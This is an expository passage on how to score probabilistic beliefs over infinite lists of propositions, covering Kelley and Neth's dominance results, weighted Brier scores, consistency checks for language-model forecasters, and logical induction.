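If the number is 7, then "at most 7", "at most 8" and all the later propositions are true. The model has a penalty of 1 on each, so its total penalty is infinite, and the same happens whatever the number is. A model that is certain the number is 7 always has a finite total. If the number is really 10, this model is wrong only about "at most 7", "at most 8" and "at most 9", for a total of 3. If the number is a million, the total is 999,993. Certainty about an arbitrary number therefore dominates the first model's coherent credences.

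Stricter laws of probability, which also cover infinite sums, don't solve the problem. In Kelley's other example, the propositions are "the number is at least *N*", each with a credence of 1/√(*N* + 1). If the number is 7, the penalties for the false propositions are 1/9, 1/10, 1/11 and so on, and their sum also grows without limit. Kelley and Neth suggest that someone could have these credences about the energy released in a particle collision, and that they could match the best physical theory. An evaluator who added up the penalties would then rank the model with the right physical probabilities below the one that is certain of 7, whatever the result of the experiment.

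Kelley and Neth also prove a more general result. They consider infinite lists that include, for every finite group of possible worlds, the proposition that the actual world is one of them. Take any two worlds, *V* and *W*:

1. Infinitely many propositions on the list are true in *W* and false in *V*.
2. With equal weights, a model can have a finite total in *W* only if its credences in those propositions approach 1.
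3. Its total in *V* is then infinite. So no set of credences has a finite total in more than one world.
4. A model that is certain of one complete picture of the world has a total of 0 if that picture is right. It therefore does at least as well in every world as any model with a finite total only there, and strictly better in that one.

The only credences that no others beat in this sense are those that assign certainty to one complete picture, whether it is true or false. Even a model that splits its credence equally between two pictures has an infinite total score in every world. This happens for the same reason as in Vander Laan's proof, where a single difference about rain in Oslo produced infinitely many others.

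### What survives from the finite case

Kelley proves that for any incoherent credences over a list of claims that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, some coherent credences score at least as well in every world and better in at least one. If the incoherent credences have a finite total penalty in every world, some coherent credences do better in all of them. The theorem covers the Brier rule and similar rules that cap the penalty for a single claim, so it excludes the logarithmic rule. Kelley leaves open whether the coherent replacement can always be chosen so that no other credences dominate it.

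The full finite result holds if exactly one proposition on the list is true, as with "the number is exactly 0", "the number is exactly 1" and so on. The lottery model gives each of these a credence of 0, so it misses one truth and its total is 1. To see that no rival dominates it, let *d*ₙ be the rival's credence in "exactly *n*" and *S* the sum of the squares of all its credences. If the number is *n*, the rival's total is

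(1 − *d*ₙ)² + *S* − *d*ₙ² = 1 − 2*d*ₙ + *S*

This is at most 1 for every *n* only if every *d*ₙ is at least *S*/2. If *S* were above zero, infinitely many credences would be at least *S*/2, so the sum of their squares would be infinite, and so would the rival's total. So *S* must be zero, and the rival has the same credences as the lottery model.

The same opinions about the same lottery are therefore undominated when the propositions are worded with "exactly" and dominated when they are worded with "at most". As with Miller's weather words, the result depends on how the evaluator divides the facts into propositions.

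For other lists, Kelley's main theorem requires coherent credences to have a finite expected total. It also requires a dominated set of credences to stay dominated when certain limiting worlds are added. The "at most" list fails the second condition because credences of 0 are perfectly accurate in an added world where the number exceeds every whole number.

### Weights with a finite total

Another way to keep the total finite is to give the first proposition a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so no model's total Brier penalty can exceed 1. Kelley reports a theorem by Sean Walsh that these weights restore the whole finite result. In the "at most" lottery, if the number is 10, the zero credences have a penalty of 1/1,024 and certainty that the number is 7 has one of 7/1,024, so the wild guess no longer beats the zero credences in every case.

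The drawback is that a few propositions dominate the score. With halving weights, the first ten have 99.9% of the weight. Weights that shrink more slowly, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, ..., give the first ten about 91% and the first thousand 99.9%. Any weights with a finite total concentrate nearly all of it on finitely many propositions. This makes the score practical, because an evaluator using halving weights can find the total to within a thousandth by checking only ten propositions. But it also means that the score is in effect a test on a finite list. Weights that add up to 1 are the frequencies of questions in a population.

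The choice of which proposition comes first can decide the ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that the list contains infinitely many propositions about arithmetic and infinitely many about geography. Model H has a Brier penalty of 0.01 on each arithmetic proposition and 0.16 on each geographical one, and Model J has the reverse. The evaluator alternates the two subjects and uses the halving weights. The subject that comes first gets 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 of the weight, and the other gets 1/3:

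| Order | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, geography, arithmetic, … | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Geography, arithmetic, geography, … | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Both lists contain every proposition exactly once, and the models' probabilities are the same in both.

The reversal happens because the weights belong to places on the list. Kelley points out that if each proposition keeps its own weight, the order makes no difference, because the penalties are never negative. But then the evaluator has to decide which proposition gets a weight of 1/2 and which gets a millionth, which is the same judgement about importance as weighting a drug's maximum dose against the colour of the tablets. Kelley and Neth note that such weights also conflict with an assumption behind many accuracy arguments, that each credence counts roughly equally.

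One way to avoid weighting every proposition is to score only a representative part of a model's credences, such as its credences in complete descriptions of the world. This can miss incoherence elsewhere. Suppose a model gives 50% to Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, 30% to Kraków and 20% to everywhere else. Those three probabilities are coherent, but the model might also give 95% to "Warsaw or Kraków", which should get 80%.

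The other approach is to look at finite subsets of the credences. Mark Schervish and colleagues proved in 2009 that a set of credences of any size is coherent exactly when none of its finite subsets is dominated. Kelley and Neth object that the whole set can be irrational even if every finite subset is rational. The theorem is still useful to an evaluator, because any incoherence will show up in some finite group of claims.

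### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests systems whose answers nobody can mark by looking for answers that are inconsistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give at least 50% to Argentina surviving the group stage. A model that gives less has made at least one mistake, though the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Evaluators can produce negations, paraphrases and combinations of claims without limit, and can check the model's answers for consistency without an answer key.

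The researchers put 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models, which are now old. They took most of the questions from Autocast, an existing dataset, and created the rest with some help from GPT-4. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
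| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move the right way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't comparable, because Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the discrepancy in the Bayes check. A difference of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation there, while the negation check requires a difference of 0.2. Still, GPT-4 improved much less on the Bayes check than on the others. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, since asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it.

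Improving one kind of consistency didn't improve the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its negation failures fell to 2.9%. But its paraphrase failures rose to 17.3% and its Bayes failures to 68.6%.

The method also finds errors in systems that are better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, but it changed the evaluation of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.

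### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts different checks on a common scale by treating a model's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves a claim's price from *p* to *p*′ gains ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. The inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee.

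Suppose the model gives a claim the probability *a* and its negation *b*, and a trader moves these prices to *r* and 1 − *r*. Adding up the gains on both gives

ln[*r*² / (*a*(1 − *b*))] if the claim is true

ln[(1 − *r*)² / ((1 − *a*)*b*)] if it is false

The guaranteed profit is highest when the two are equal. Solving for *r* and substituting gives

profit = −2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

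If *a* is 50% and *b* is 60%, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and makes 0.01 whichever is true. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. For 89% and 1%, whose sum also misses 100% by ten points, the profit is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can be a large difference in odds.

They ran ten checks on eight models, using questions from forecasting sites and others that a model generated from news articles. All the questions had been resolved by September 2024, so the researchers could compare inconsistency with Brier penalties. The table shows some results for the betting measure. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

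| Check | o1-mini's failures, forecasting sites | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| *P* and *Q* | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| *P* or *Q* | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| *P*, then *Q* given *P* | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the fifth row requires the probability of *P*, multiplied by the probability of *Q* given *P*, to equal the probability of both. It predicted accuracy well, but the negation check's correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets of questions. Some of the overall correlation arises because stronger models do better on tests in general. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam, correlated with the same Brier penalties at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks together.

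A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues mention that answering 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and by the formulas they list, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the check in the fifth row because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. In another experiment, they replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the prices a trader would have moved them to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A developer who trained a model to pass a fixed set of checks might get the same result.

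Evaluators can use these checks to score a model's forecasts before the events are resolved. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on events that will be resolved in or before 2028. But an evaluator has to choose which claims to combine. To avoid odd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, the researchers had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check.

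The negation check works for present facts too, as the mismatched answers to "is it true?" and "is it false?" showed.

### Logical induction

No real system can be expected to assign fully coherent probabilities. A true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2, even from a system that hasn't had time to compute the digit.

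*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard. Each day, a reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The time a program needs to compute a trader's strategy can grow no faster than some fixed power of the day's number (polynomial time). A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound, counting only outcomes that the published proofs haven't ruled out. The reasoner meets the standard if no such trader exploits its prices. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition.

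Several guarantees follow from this criterion. The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader holding at most one share could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time, with no bound on the total profit. The prices are also coherent in the long run, and the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for large *n* if it has no efficient way to predict the digits.

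Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a program can meet the criterion. The program has to guard against infinitely many traders, so it gives them weights with a finite sum. Trader number *k*, with a budget of *b* dollars, gets a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*). The program then sets each day's prices so that the weighted mixture of traders can gain almost nothing.

None of this gives an evaluator a test to run. A test ends after finitely many days, when every trader's profit is still finite, so no result could show whether a model meets the criterion. A program also cannot calculate, in general, how long a reasoner will need to become confident in a provable sentence. If it could, it would give a deadline for reaching each level of confidence, and an unprovable sentence would miss one of them because its probability approaches a limit below 1. A program could then decide whether any given sentence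 is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. Deciding this is known to be impossible for theories such as ordinary arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Coherent falsehoods

A model that is certain of a complete, consistent but false picture of the world passes every consistency check. Logical induction partly avoids this problem because a theorem prover supplies truths, and a reasoner that keeps assigning a low probability to a proven theorem loses money to anyone who bets on it. A theorem prover can't establish facts such as Marie Curie's birthplace, so someone has to check those claims against a source.

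Consistency alone can rank two models in the wrong order. In an invented example, one model gives 0% to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and 100% to its negation, while another gives 95% and 12%. The first model is consistent, while the second fails the negation check and allows a guaranteed profit of about 0.016. But Curie was born in Warsaw, so the total Brier penalty on the two claims is 2 for the consistent model and about 0.017 for the inconsistent one.
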